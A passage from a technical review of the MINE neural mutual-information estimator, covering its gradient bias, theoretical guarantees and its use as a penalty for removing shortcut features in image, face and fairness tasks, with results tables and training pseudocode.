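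Shuffling is necessary because the data contain only matched pairs, so independent pairs have to be constructed from them, as Tsur, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) point out in *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces*. A random reordering leaves one item in its original place on average, whatever the batch size, so a typical batch of "shuffled" pairs still includes a matched one. *Mutual Information Estimation via f-Divergence and Data Derangements* (2023) proposes reorderings that move every item. Fritschek, Schaefer and Wunder (2020), in *Neural Mutual Information Estimation for Channel Coding*, instead used every mismatched combination in the batch. A batch of 64 then gives 4,032 shuffled pairs, but the critic has to run on all of them.

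### Why the batch gradient is biased

Unlike the gradient of the cross-entropy, MINE's gradient from a random batch is not correct on average. Differentiating the bound with respect to the critic's weights gives

$$\nabla V = \mathbb{E}_P[\nabla T] - \frac{\mathbb{E}_Q[e^{T}\,\nabla T]}{\mathbb{E}_Q[e^{T}]}.$$

A batch gives unbiased estimates of the numerator and denominator in the last term, but the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages.

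The digit example shows the effect with a very small batch. Suppose the critic already gives the best scores and the batch contains two independently drawn shuffled pairs. The derivative with respect to the score for agreeing pairs should be $0.95 - 0.95 = 0$, since no change can improve the critic. In the batch, the ratio is 1 if both shuffled pairs agree (probability one quarter), 0.95 if one does (one half) and 0 if neither does (one quarter). Its average is 0.725, so the derivative averages $0.95 - 0.725 = 0.225$. The updates therefore keep raising the score for agreeing pairs and lowering the score for disagreeing pairs, which pushes the critic past its optimum.

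The estimate is also too high on average, because MINE subtracts the logarithm of a noisy average, which tends to fall below the logarithm of the true average. With two shuffled pairs and the best critic, the subtracted term averages −0.415 instead of zero, so the estimate averages 0.910 nats. The true value is 0.495, and two binary labels cannot share more than 0.693. With 100 independent pairs, the estimate is too high by only about 0.004 and the derivative by about 0.001. The error is small here because no pair has a weight $e^T$ above 1.9. It grows when a few rare pairs dominate the average, as they do when the variables are strongly dependent.

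The Donsker–Varadhan expression is a lower bound on mutual information when its averages are exact, but not when they are estimated from a batch. Tsur and colleagues state this guarantee for any fixed critic only in the limit of large samples, and Fritschek and colleagues note that the sampled estimate is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

Belghazi and colleagues reduce the gradient bias by replacing the denominator with an exponential moving average. After each batch they update a running value

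$$m \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,m + \alpha\,\frac1b\sum_{i=1}^{b} e^{\,T(z_y^{(i)},\,z_c^{(\pi(i))})},$$

where $\alpha$ is a small number, and then divide by $m$ in the gradient. Because $m$ draws on many batches, it is much less noisy than a single batch average. If it equalled its true value of 1 in the two-pair example, the ratio would average 0.95 and the unwanted push would vanish.

In practice $m$ also contains values from older versions of the critic, so it lags behind the current one. The lag shrinks as the critic changes more slowly, so Belghazi and colleagues say that small learning rates can make the bias arbitrarily small. They found that the correction improved MINE's overall performance. The same technique appears outside mutual information estimation, for example in *Learning Unnormalized Statistical Models via Compositional Optimization* (2023), where the loss also contains the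 logarithm of an average.

According to Ben-Shimon, Hirshberg and Bar-Sinai (2025) in *Machine Learning the Entropy to Estimate Free Energy Differences without Sampling Transitions*, some bias remains. They kept the moving average but also used batches of 1,200, which makes each denominator less noisy. Separately, the objective leaves the constant $C$ free, so the critic's scores can drift together, and with small batches they can explode. *Combating the Instability of Mutual Information-based Losses via Regularization* (2020) adds a loss term that keeps the scores within a limited range.

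Belghazi and colleagues also tested a variant, MINE-*f*, that avoids the ratio altogether. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_P[T] - \mathbb{E}_Q[e^{T-1}],$$

which is also a lower bound on mutual information. There is no logarithm around the average, so batch gradients are unbiased. However, for any given critic this bound is never higher than the Donsker–Varadhan one, and it reaches the true value only when the constant $C$ is exactly 1. With the scores 0.642 and −2.303 it gives 0.127 nats instead of 0.495.

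### What the theorems guarantee

Belghazi and colleagues proved that MINE is strongly consistent. For any error $\varepsilon$, there is a critic architecture for which the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true mutual information, with probability one, once the sample is large enough. The theorem assumes that the variables are bounded and have densities, and that the critic is a feedforward network with continuous activations and bounded weights.

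The proof separates two sources of error. One is the limited flexibility of the network. If $T^*$ is the exact log density ratio (with $C = 0$), then the bound obtained from any other critic $T$ falls short of the mutual information by at most

$$\mathbb{E}_P[T^* - T] + \mathbb{E}_Q[e^{T} - e^{T^*}],$$

and a large enough network can approximate $T^*$ closely enough to make this as small as desired. The other source is the finite sample. For a fixed architecture with bounded weights, sample averages converge to true averages for all possible settings of the weights at once, so the best value on the sample converges to the best value on the whole distribution.

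A second theorem gives a sample size for this second part. Let the critic have $d$ weights, with their overall size (the norm of the weight vector) at most $K$. Let its scores lie between $-M$ and $M$, and change by at most $L$ times any change in the weights. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the best value that this architecture can reach, provided the number of samples satisfies

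$$n \ge \frac{2M^2\left(d\ln(16KL\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon) + 2dM + \ln(2/\delta)\right)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For the four features of the digit network, a critic with two hidden layers of 512 units has 265,729 weights. If $M$ is 2.303, as the best critic in the worked example requires, and $K = L = 1$, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 nats with 95% confidence takes about 4.5 billion samples. Müller and colleagues had 19,504 training images. Worst-case bounds for neural networks are often this pessimistic, so MINE may still work on small datasets, but the bound does not guarantee it.

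This argument actually requires even more samples than stated, because the proof contains a mistake. It applies Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities, to both $T$ and $e^T$, and uses a range of order $M$ for both. But $e^T$ can lie anywhere between $e^{-M}$ and $e^{M}$. With the correct range, the same steps give a sample size that grows like $e^{4M}$ instead of $M^2$. A sharper argument might reduce the exponent, but the printed proof does not establish polynomial dependence on $M$. This matters most when there is much information to estimate, because strongly dependent variables require large scores.

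Sreekumar and Goldfeld (2021), in *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences*, criticised the 2018 theory on another point, that it does not quantify the error from the network's limited flexibility. They combined both sources of error into one bound for networks with a single hidden layer. With $k$ hidden units and $n$ samples, the total error is of order

$$k^{-1/2} + n^{-1/2},$$

so halving the bound takes four times as many units and four times as many samples. The result requires sufficiently smooth densities. Under that condition the rate does not worsen exponentially with the number of features.

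All of these theorems define the estimate as the highest value that any setting of the critic's weights achieves on the sample. They don't establish how close gradient ascent gets to that value. Foss and Lamperski (2025) point out in *A Neural Network Algorithm for KL Divergence Estimation with Quantitative Error Bounds* that the optimisation problem for a deep critic is non-convex, and that the 2018 algorithm is not guaranteed to solve it. If the critic got stuck at constant output, the estimate would be zero however large the sample, without contradicting any of the theorems.

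Foss and Lamperski obtained such a guarantee by restricting the critic to a single hidden layer with fixed random weights. They train only the output weights, which makes the problem convex. Their algorithm processes one matched and one shuffled sample per step and keeps a running value in the denominator, much like the 2018 moving average. After $N$ steps with $m$ hidden units, the error is of order $m^{-1/2} + N^{-1/3}$ with high probability.

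The constants in that bound can be very large because they grow exponentially with a measure of how rough the log density ratio is, and this measure is usually unknown. The guarantee also applies to two fixed distributions, but a dependence penalty changes the distributions during training. In tests with two and five dimensions, the method was generally less accurate than a standard estimator from the scikit-learn library.

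### The tests on known distributions

Belghazi and colleagues first tested MINE on Gaussian variables, for which the exact answer is available. They drew pairs of vectors in which each component of one vector had correlation $\rho$ with the matching component of the other and none with the rest. With $k$ components, the true mutual information is

$$I = -\frac{k}{2}\ln(1-\rho^2).$$

At $\rho = 0.9$ this is 1.66 nats for two components and 16.6 for twenty. They compared MINE with Kraskov and colleagues' established method, which estimates mutual information from the distances between nearby data points. In two dimensions both estimates were almost indistinguishable from the true value. In twenty dimensions MINE was clearly closer to it than Kraskov's method, and it also gave higher and more accurate estimates than MINE-*f*. They plotted the results as curves and gave no numerical error for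 either method.

The twenty-dimensional result was good evidence that a network could estimate mutual information where older methods struggled, but the test was a favourable one. For Gaussian variables, the best critic is a quadratic function of the inputs, which a small network can approximate well, and the distributions stayed fixed while the critic trained. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) tested many estimators on a wider range of distributions and found that their estimates consistently levelled off when the true mutual information was high.

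In a second test, of nonlinear dependence, Belghazi and colleagues drew $X$ uniformly between −1 and 1 in two dimensions and set $Y = f(X) + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise, $\sigma$ its strength and $f(x)$ is $x$, $x^3$ or $\sin x$. They report that the estimates depended on the strength of the noise and not on the function, and present this as the correct behaviour, but the true mutual information also depends somewhat on the function. Cubing moves most values closer to zero, so the same noise obscures more of the differences between them. At low noise, the true mutual information for $x^3$ is about 0.9 nats per component lower than for $x$. The test does show that MINE detects nonlinear dependence, but similar estimates for the three functions don't show that the estimates are accurate.

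More recently, Ben-Shimon and colleagues used MINE to estimate the mutual information between neighbouring regions of simulated metal, then used the estimates to calculate the metal's entropy as a solid and as a liquid. The resulting melting temperature for sodium was closer to the measured value than the one from an established simulation method, and the same network worked for aluminium without retuning. This was possible because the distributions were again fixed and because they used a great deal of computation, training the critic for 150,000 batches of 1,200. Training an encoder with a MINE penalty changes the distribution at every update, so it is impractical to train the critic for that long for each estimate.

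### The MNIST bottleneck experiment

In two of the paper's three applications, Belghazi and colleagues used MINE to increase mutual information. One was training generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Such generators often produce only a few kinds of image. The researchers tested a generator that also maximised the estimated information between its output and part of its random input. On a dataset of three stacked digits, it produced all 1,000 possible combinations, as did an existing method called PacGAN. Because mutual information has no upper limit, its gradient could overwhelm the rest of the training, so they kept it no larger than the generator's main gradient. A lower bound is suitable for maximising mutual information because raising the bound guarantees that the true value is at least as high,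 apart from sampling error.

The third application was the information bottleneck, and it is the only one of the three that minimises mutual information, as a shortcut penalty does. The loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}(y;z) + \beta\, I(x;z),$$

with MINE supplying the second term. Alemi and colleagues had used an upper bound for that term, which requires an encoder whose output density has a known formula. MINE needs only samples, so Belghazi and colleagues could try three kinds of encoder. The first adds Gaussian noise to the features, as in the earlier work. The second adds noise to the image before encoding it, and the third gives the encoder a noise vector as an extra input. They kept the earlier set-up, in which a fully connected network classifies MNIST digits without using the arrangement of the pixels.

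| Method | Test error (%) |
|---|---|
| No regularisation | 1.38 |
| Variational bottleneck | 1.13 |
| Variational bottleneck, noise added to the image | 1.06 |
| MINE, noise added to the features | 1.11 |
| MINE, noise as an extra input | 1.10 |
| MINE, noise added to the image | 1.01 |

Belghazi and colleagues conclude that MINE is superior in these settings. The better MINE model misclassified 1.01% of the 10,000 test images, against 1.13% for the variational bottleneck, a difference of 12 images. But that MINE model also had noise added to its input images, which helps by itself. As a control, they tested the variational bottleneck with the same kind of noise, and its error rate was 1.06%. So 7 of the 12 images can be attributed to the noise and 5 to the change of estimator. With noise added to the features in both methods, the difference is 2 images.

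The MINE figures are averages over ten training runs, but the paper doesn't report how much the runs varied, so readers can't tell whether a difference of 5 images exceeds the ordinary variation. The origin of the control is also unclear, because the caption credits all results other than MINE's to Alemi and colleagues, whose own table has no row for added image noise.

Small differences in training can easily change the error on this task by more than the gap between MINE and its noise-matched control. Alemi and colleagues reran two other regularisation methods and got errors of 1.36% and 1.40%. Pereyra and colleagues, whose network architecture they had adopted, had reported 1.17% and 1.23% for the same methods. Alemi and colleagues attributed the discrepancies to slightly different hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate that people choose before training). The discrepancies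 amount to 19 and 17 images, each more than three times that gap.

The experiment shows that a network can train against a MINE estimate without losing accuracy. But test error does not measure how much information about the image the features kept, and Belghazi and colleagues did not measure this separately. MNIST also contains no planted shortcut, and its test images resemble its training images, so relying on a shortcut would not have lowered a model's test accuracy.

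## 2019 to 2021: training cross-entropy and MINE together

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Not to Learn*, which they presented at a conference in 2019, put both terms into one loss. They wanted features with low cross-entropy for the task label and low mutual information with the shortcut label:

$$\min\; \mathrm{CE}(y;z) + \lambda\, I(z;c).$$

They did not use MINE for the second term. Since $H(c)$ is constant, the encoder only has to raise $H(c\mid z)$, which they estimated from an adversary's predictions $r(c\mid z)$. With $\kappa$ as a second weight, the training problem became

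$$\min_{\text{encoder, classifier}}\;\max_{\text{adversary}}\;\; \mathrm{CE}(y;z) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_c r(c\mid z)\ln r(c\mid z)\Big] - \kappa\,\mathrm{CE}(r).$$

The encoder reduces the middle term, while the adversary is held fixed, by producing features for which the adversary spreads its predictions evenly. The last term is ordinary gradient reversal. The middle term matches the mutual information, up to a constant, only if the adversary's probabilities are correct. An undertrained adversary that spreads its predictions evenly on every image lowers the loss as much as features without shortcut information do, which is the weakness that Elazar and Goldberg had found.

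Still, the extra term improved accuracy. Kim and colleagues trained a network on 10,047 photographs of bright dogs and dark cats and tested it on dark dogs and bright cats. Accuracy was 75.0% with plain training, 83.6% with gradient reversal alone, and 90.3% with the full loss.

They also built two tests that later papers reused. In the first, each of the ten MNIST digits has its own mean colour. Each training image gets a random colour near its digit's mean, while each test image gets a random colour near any one of the ten means, regardless of its digit. A smaller spread around the means makes colour a more reliable guide to the digit in training. The second test uses photographs of celebrities. The classifier has to predict gender, and age is the shortcut.

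### From a constraint to a training loop

Ragonesi, Volpi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation*, replaced the adversary with MINE. They had posted a first version in March 2020. Let $\theta$ be the encoder's weights, $\psi$ those of the task classifier and $\phi$ those of the critic. Their starting point is a constraint:

$$\min_{\theta,\psi}\; \mathrm{CE}(y;z) \quad\text{subject to}\quad I(z;c) = 0.$$

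Ragonesi and colleagues then move the constraint into the loss as $\lambda I(z;c)$ and call the result the Lagrangian of the problem. A full Lagrangian method would adjust $\lambda$ until the constraint held, but they fix it in advance as a penalty weight. A fixed weight will generally leave some shortcut information in the features, because the gradient of mutual information vanishes at its minimum of zero.

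Replacing the unknown mutual information with the MINE estimate $V$ gives

$$\min_{\theta,\psi}\Big[\mathrm{CE}(y;z) + \lambda\,\max_{\phi} V(\phi,\theta)\Big].$$

Ragonesi and colleagues approximate the inner maximum with a loop.

1. Train the critic for $K$ steps of the MINE algorithm while the encoder stays fixed, with shortcut labels in place of shortcut features.
2. Draw a new batch and compute both the cross-entropy and $V$.
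3. Update the encoder and the classifier once, with learning rate $\eta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\big(\mathrm{CE} + \lambda V\big), \qquad \psi \leftarrow \psi - \eta\,\nabla_\psi\,\mathrm{CE}.$$

The classifier's weights do not appear in $V$, so only the cross-entropy trains them. (The printed formula for the cross-entropy lacks its minus sign, which anyone implementing the method from the paper needs to restore.)

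The encoder learns from the critic by backpropagation. The critic's input is the feature vector joined to the shortcut label. The gradient runs from the critic's output back to this input, stops at the label, which is fixed data, and continues through the features into the encoder. For image $i$ in a batch of $b$, the gradient that arrives at the features is

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial z_i} = \frac1b\,\frac{\partial T(z_i, c_i)}{\partial z_i} \;-\; w_i\,\frac{\partial T(z_i, c_{\pi(i)})}{\partial z_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{T(z_i, c_{\pi(i)})}}{\sum_j e^{T(z_j, c_{\pi(j)})}}.$$

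The encoder moves against this gradient, so it lowers the score of the matched pair and raises the score of the shuffled one. Suppose one feature is high for thick digits and low for thin ones. The critic will give a high score to a high feature value paired with the label "thick". The penalty pushes the feature down for thick digits and up for thin ones, until the two groups overlap and the critic can no longer use it to match labels to images. The cross-entropy loss pushes the feature in the opposite direction.

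### The loop for two branches

With two learned branches, the shortcut features $z_c$ replace the shortcut label in the critic's input. The gradient of $V$ then reaches the encoder through both halves of the input, and a second classifier has to keep the shortcut in its own branch. The loop becomes:

```
repeat until training ends:

    repeat K times:
        draw a batch of images
        compute z_y and z_c, with the encoder fixed
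        shuffle z_c within the batch
        V = mean of T(z_y, z_c)
            - ln( mean of exp T(z_y, shuffled z_c) )
        change the critic to INCREASE V

    draw a new batch of images with labels y and c
    compute z_y and z_c
    L_y = cross-entropy for y, predicted from z_y
    L_c = cross-entropy for c, predicted from z_c
    V   = as above, with the critic fixed
    change the task classifier to reduce L_y
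    change the shortcut classifier to reduce L_c
    change the encoder to reduce L_y + L_c + lambda * V
```

| Loss | Encoder | Task classifier | Shortcut classifier | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_y$ | reduces it | reduces it | – | – |
| $L_c$ | reduces it | – | reduces it | – |
| $V$ | reduces it, weighted by $\lambda$ | – | – | increases it |

The last row is easy to implement incorrectly. If one optimiser updates all the weights to reduce the total loss, it also trains the critic to reduce $V$. The critic can do this by scoring pairs badly, which lowers the estimate while the features stay as dependent on the shortcut as before.

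The same loop works outside classification. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization* (Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti, 2025) used MINE to reduce the information shared by two groups of units in a recurrent network. The tasks included holding two independent bits in memory and separating two mixed chaotic signals. The networks performed well, and the two groups took on different functions. Each of these tasks has two independent parts, so separating the groups did not conflict with the task.

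### Results on coloured digits

Ragonesi and colleagues penalised the mutual information between the features and the colour label, with $\lambda = 1$. The table gives accuracy on the test digits, whose colours are unrelated to their class. The column headings give the colour spread in training, and the ± figures show the variation across three runs.

| Accuracy (%) | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.050 |
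|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 47.6 ± 0.5 | 66.4 ± 0.7 | 78.5 ± 0.3 | 87.0 ± 0.1 |
| Moyer and colleagues | 71.7 | 88.3 | 88.7 | 91.4 |
| Kim and colleagues | 81.8 | 91.1 | 93.6 | 95.5 |
| MINE penalty | 86.4 ± 5.2 | 95.9 ± 0.8 | 97.5 ± 0.1 | 98.2 ± 0.1 |

The improvement over plain training is far larger than the variation between runs, and it is greatest where colour is most misleading. The advantage over Kim and colleagues is less certain at a spread of 0.020, where the lead of 4.6 points is smaller than the ± figure. The evidence is better at 0.030, where the lead is 4.8 points and the variation only 0.8. But Kim and colleagues reported no variation between runs, and their network had four convolutional layers, while Ragonesi and colleagues used two.

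### Results on faces

The face data have two training sets. The first contains only women under 30 and men aged 40 or over, and the second contains only older women and younger men. A network trained on one set is tested on the other, where the link between age and gender is reversed, and then on a more neutral test set.

| Accuracy (%) | Set 1 → set 2 | Set 1 → neutral | Set 2 → set 1 | Set 2 → neutral |
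|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training (Kim and colleagues) | 59.9 | 84.4 | 57.8 | 69.8 |
| Adversarial penalty (Kim and colleagues) | 68.0 | 86.7 | 64.2 | 74.5 |
| Plain training (Ragonesi and colleagues) | 65.0 ± 2.0 | 84.9 ± 0.7 | 57.6 ± 1.3 | 70.8 ± 0.8 |
| MINE penalty (Ragonesi and colleagues) | 69.1 ± 1.0 | 87.6 ± 1.0 | 65.1 ± 3.6 | 76.2 ± 2.2 |

MINE's lead over the adversarial penalty is between 0.9 and 1.7 points, which is about the size of the variation between runs or smaller. The figures from 2020 were lower, at 68.4, 87.2, 63.1 and 74.5. The third is below Kim and colleagues' figure, and the last is level with it.

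Even these small differences come from experiments that were set up differently. Ragonesi and colleagues used a larger network, ResNet-50 instead of ResNet-18. Trained on the full sets of about 36,000 and 17,000 images, their plain network scored well above the published baseline, so they cut each set to 2,000 images to make the baselines comparable. Their neutral test set had 22,468 faces of all ages, while Kim and colleagues' had 13,129 and left out people in their thirties.

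Both teams suggest that the results on faces are weaker because age and gender both affect how a face looks, whereas a digit's colour has nothing to do with its shape. Removing information about age can therefore damage information about gender, and vice versa. The training sets also make the task harder. In the first, all the female faces are young and all the male faces are older, so any features that reveal gender also reveal the age group, and an accurate classifier cannot satisfy $I(z;c) = 0$ on such data.

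Ragonesi and colleagues also tried two fairness tasks, where the goal is to treat groups alike and better accuracy on new data is not expected. They measured the gap between groups in the true-positive rate, the share of actual positives that the classifier identifies. On US census records, with gender as the attribute to remove, their method reached 85% accuracy with a gap of 0.03, while an existing fairness method reached 81% with a gap of 0.01. On the smaller credit dataset, with age as the attribute to remove, the two methods were almost equal. Theirs reached 74% accuracy with a gap of 0.06, and the existing method reached 73% with a gap of 0.05.

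### How long to train the critic

The number of critic updates per encoder update, $K$, mostly determines how much computation the method needs. For the digits, Ragonesi and colleagues set $K = 80$. With 60,000 images, batches of 1,024 and 150 passes through the data, this is about 8,800 encoder updates and 700,000 critic updates. In the *Supplementary Material*, they compare $K = 20$, 40 and 80 at the smallest colour spread, and report that more critic updates made training more stable and let the model fit the training data better. The running time grew in proportion to $K$. For the faces, the paper gives $K = 40$ and the supplement gives $K = 20$.

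Ragonesi and colleagues add some practical advice:

- MINE was faster and more stable with discrete shortcut labels and with short feature vectors. For the faces they inserted a layer of 128 features before the classifier and saw no loss of accuracy.
- The critic needed large batches. Where memory did not allow them, they accumulated gradients over several small batches before each update.
- They clipped the critic's gradient, as Belghazi and colleagues had done.
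- In most experiments the critic trained better with plain gradient descent than with Adam, a widely used optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. The digit experiment was an exception and used Adam throughout.

Accumulating gradients reduces the noise in MINE's gradient but keeps the bias of a small batch, so it is a weaker substitute for a large batch here than in ordinary training. This may matter for the face images, where the batch size was only 24.

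### Whether the critic competes with the encoder

In Ragonesi and colleagues' method, the critic raises $V$ and the encoder lowers it. They present the method as an alternative to adversarial training because the critic is "not competing" with the encoder, but concede in the published version that this is also a min–max problem. Seo, Lee and Han (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation*, trained cross-entropy and MINE together in much the same way, with a penalty that takes the task label into account. They describe their objective as minimax without qualification. They alternated between training the critic and the rest of the network every epoch, and fixed the penalty's weight at 5.

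Ragonesi and colleagues distinguish MINE from an adversary that predicts the shortcut label by the gradients each gives the encoder. They cite Arjovsky and Bottou (2017). *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* shows that if real and generated samples do not overlap, a perfect discriminator (the network that tells them apart) has zero gradient almost everywhere, so the generator cannot learn from it. In the paper's experiments, the gradient shrank by as much as five orders of magnitude within 4,000 discriminator updates. An adversary that predicts the shortcut label can fail in the same way. If it assigns probability $r$ to the correct value of a two-valued shortcut, the derivative of its cross-entropy with respect to its score has size $1-r$. At $r = 0.999$ that is 0.001, so the encoder receives almost no gradient when its features reveal the most about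 the shortcut. Ragonesi and colleagues argue that MINE's critic does not have this problem, because mutual information has no upper limit, so one can train the critic to convergence before every encoder update.

For two continuous branches the argument is sound. If the branches are jointly Gaussian with correlation $\rho$, the derivative of their mutual information with respect to $\rho$ is

$$\frac{d}{d\rho}\left(\tfrac12\ln\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}\right) = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho^2},$$

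which is 4.7 at $\rho = 0.9$ and about 50 at $\rho = 0.99$. A well-trained critic gives the encoder a stronger signal as the dependence grows, and clipping becomes necessary.

But Ragonesi and colleagues tested discrete shortcut labels, for which mutual information cannot exceed $H(c)$. Once the features reveal the label completely, small changes to them don't change the true mutual information, so a perfect critic gives no gradient. In the formula for $\partial V/\partial z_i$, the matched pair always has weight $1/b$, however confident the critic is. But when the label has only two values, about half the shuffled pairs also have the right label. A confident critic puts nearly all the weight $w_i$ on those pairs, and their terms cancel the matched term on average.

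A direct comparison is possible by giving an adversary the same scores as the critic. Let $N(z) = \sum_c p(c)\,e^{T(z,c)}$, and let the adversary predict $r(c\mid z) = p(c)\,e^{T(z,c)}/N(z)$. The two lower bounds on $I(z;c)$ are then

$$\text{adversary: } \mathbb{E}[T] - \mathbb{E}_z[\ln N(z)], \qquad \text{MINE: } \mathbb{E}[T] - \ln \mathbb{E}_z[N(z)].$$

The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so the adversary's bound is at least as tight as MINE's. When both networks are perfect, both bounds equal the true mutual information and give the encoder the same gradient. MINE therefore has no advantage in principle over an adversary for a discrete shortcut label, and any difference comes from how imperfect networks behave during training. MINE's advantage is that it also works when the second variable is a learned branch of unknown entropy.

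The experiments with different values of $K$ support the advice to train the critic for longer. But Ragonesi and colleagues did not test an adversary with the same network and 80 updates per step, so part of the improvement on the digits may come from the extra training rather than the estimator.

### Choosing λ without unbiased data

If the held-out data also contain the shortcut, choosing $\lambda$ by held-out accuracy favours models that use it. Ragonesi and colleagues instead propose using the largest $\lambda$ at which the model still fits the training data and the estimated mutual information still falls, which requires no unbiased examples. On the coloured digits they compared $\lambda = 0$, 0.5 and 1. Larger values gave lower mutual-information estimates and higher accuracy on the unbiased test digits, but made training less stable. They chose $\lambda = 1$ for the digits and 0.5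 for the faces.

The rule assumes that the estimates rank the models correctly, which they may not. A larger $\lambda$ also trains the encoder more strongly to lower the critic's estimate, so a lower estimate may only mean that the critic has not adapted to the encoder's current features. In *CLUB*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020) consider lower-bound estimators such as MINE unsuitable for minimisation in general and propose an upper bound instead. A partial safeguard would be to freeze each finished encoder and train a new critic on its features before comparing the models.

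The rule also assumes that the model with the least shortcut information will do best on new data. Minimising shortcut information alone would select constant features, so the rule also requires a good fit to the training data. This is a weak check, because a network can fit the training data by using the shortcut, using another shortcut that nobody labelled, or memorising examples. The assumption is plausible for the coloured digits, since colour is useless for telling digits apart. For age and gender, both teams doubt that removing the shortcut always improves accuracy. The rule is therefore best suited to cases where someone already knows that the task doesn't need the shortcut. If a few unbiased examples are available, they are a better guide.

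### Pairs from different images

Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bias-Invariant Representation by Cross-Sample Mutual Information Minimization*, moved the penalty from the shortcut label to a learned shortcut branch, an idea they took from research on domain adaptation. A shared encoder feeds two small sets of layers, one for each branch. After training every part separately, they repeat four steps:

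1. The encoder, the task branch and its classifier take one step to reduce the task loss.
2. The shortcut branch and its classifier take $K = 10$ steps to predict the shortcut label from the encoder's output. The encoder does not change.
3. The critic takes 10 steps to increase its estimate of the dependence between the branches.
4. The encoder alone takes one step to reduce that estimate, weighted by $\lambda$.

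In the two-branch loop above, the encoder is also trained to reduce $L_c$, which encourages it to keep the shortcut in $z_c$. Zhu and colleagues never reward the encoder for representing the shortcut. They use a shortcut branch to look for any shortcut information left in the shared features, and discard the branch after training.

They also changed what counts as a matched pair. Their critic treats the task features of one image and the shortcut features of another as matched if the two images have similar shortcut labels. For the coloured digits this means colours that differ by at most one step in each colour channel. All other pairs count as unmatched. The critic maximises

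$$-\ln\!\big(1 + \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[e^{-T}]\big) - \ln\!\big(1 + \mathbb{E}_{\text{unmatched}}[e^{T}]\big).$$

If the critic cannot tell the two kinds of pair apart, the best value is $-2\ln 2 = -1.39$, and it approaches zero as the critic gets closer to separating them perfectly. The value measures dependence but does not estimate mutual information in nats.

Zhu and colleagues argue that pairs from a single image are not enough, because removing the link between a red 0 and its own shade of red may leave links to the pinks and rubies of other images. This could not happen with exact mutual information, because features independent of colour are independent of every shade. The argument is stronger for an estimate from small batches, where cross-image pairs give the critic many more matched examples. Cross-image pairs also make the penalty act less on details that both branches encode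 about one image, such as the slant of a digit, because matched pairs usually combine two images. The critic can still use anything correlated with colour, which in the training data includes the digit itself.

On the coloured digits, their full method reached 94.3% at a spread of 0.020 and 98.5% at 0.050, compared with 86.4% and 98.2% for Ragonesi and colleagues. At 0.020, the same two-branch set-up with a standard estimator reached 89.6%, so part of the improvement does not depend on the new estimator. The new estimator raised the result to 93.3%, and also comparing how each image relates to its neighbours in the batch raised it to 94.3%. These figures are averages of three runs, given without the variation between runs.

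On the faces, Zhu and colleagues reached 70.4% and 68.1% on the reversed sets and 87.0% and 78.7% on the neutral set. These results are 0.3 to 4.2 points higher than those of Kim and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues also tried to detect Parkinson's disease from how people tap on a phone, with age as the shortcut because most of the patients were older. On a test set balanced by age, their method had an AUROC of 77.2%, compared with 75.9% for Kim and colleagues' method and 73.5% for plain training.

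Zhu and colleagues tried $\lambda$ values of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 10, but do not say which data they used to choose the value. They published the trade-off for one task, predicting income from census records while removing gender and race. The disparity figures below measure how differently the classifier treats the groups.

| λ | Balanced accuracy (%) | Gender disparity | Race disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
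| 1 | 81.4 | 0.118 | 0.061 |
| 10 | 80.4 | 0.060 | 0.042 |
| 20 | 78.9 | 0.058 | 0.035 |
| 40 | 78.5 | 0.063 | 0.030 |

Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 nearly halved the gender disparity and lowered accuracy by one point. Raising it from 10 to 40 lowered accuracy by almost two more points without improving the gender disparity.

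## 2018 to 2026: how far the estimate can be trusted while it is minimised

MINE's critic raises a lower bound on mutual information, and the encoder then pushes that bound down. As with an adversary, the bound can fall while the true value stays where it is. The proof of the Donsker–Varadhan bound gives the size of the gap. With exact averages, the critic's value is

$$V = I(z_y;z_c) - D(P\,\|\,G),$$

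where $P$ is the distribution of matched pairs and $G$ is the shuffled distribution after the critic's scores have reweighted it. The encoder can lower $V$ by making the branches less dependent, which is the aim, or by making the critic fit them worse. With a perfect critic the second term is zero. Since it can't go lower, small changes to the encoder have no first-order effect on it, and the gradient of $V$ equals the gradient of the true mutual information. The method is therefore sound to the extent that the critic stays close to perfect while the features move.

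### Dependence that a critic misses

Suppose the task branch has one feature, $z_y$, which takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, and the shortcut branch has the feature $z_c = z_y^2$, which is 0 for thin digits and 1 for thick ones. The task branch determines thickness completely, so the mutual information equals the entropy of $z_c$:

$$I(z_y;z_c) = -\tfrac13\ln\tfrac13 - \tfrac23\ln\tfrac23 = 0.637 \text{ nats}.$$

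Now restrict the critic to the product of the two features plus linear terms, $T = a\,z_y z_c + b\,z_y + d\,z_c + e$. In matched pairs the product equals $z_y^3$, which averages zero. In shuffled pairs it also averages zero, because $z_y$ does. The other terms have the same average in both cases, since shuffling doesn't change the distribution of either feature. Hence $\mathbb{E}_P[T] = \mathbb{E}_Q[T]$, and because the logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms,

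$$V = \mathbb{E}_Q[T] - \ln\mathbb{E}_Q[e^T] \le 0.$$

This critic does best by giving every pair the same score, which makes the estimate zero. More data or longer training would not help, but adding the terms $z_y^2$ and $z_y^2 z_c$ to the critic would let the estimate approach 0.637. A linear probe on $z_y$ also fails, because it identifies thickness correctly for at most two thirds of the images, the same accuracy as always predicting "thick".

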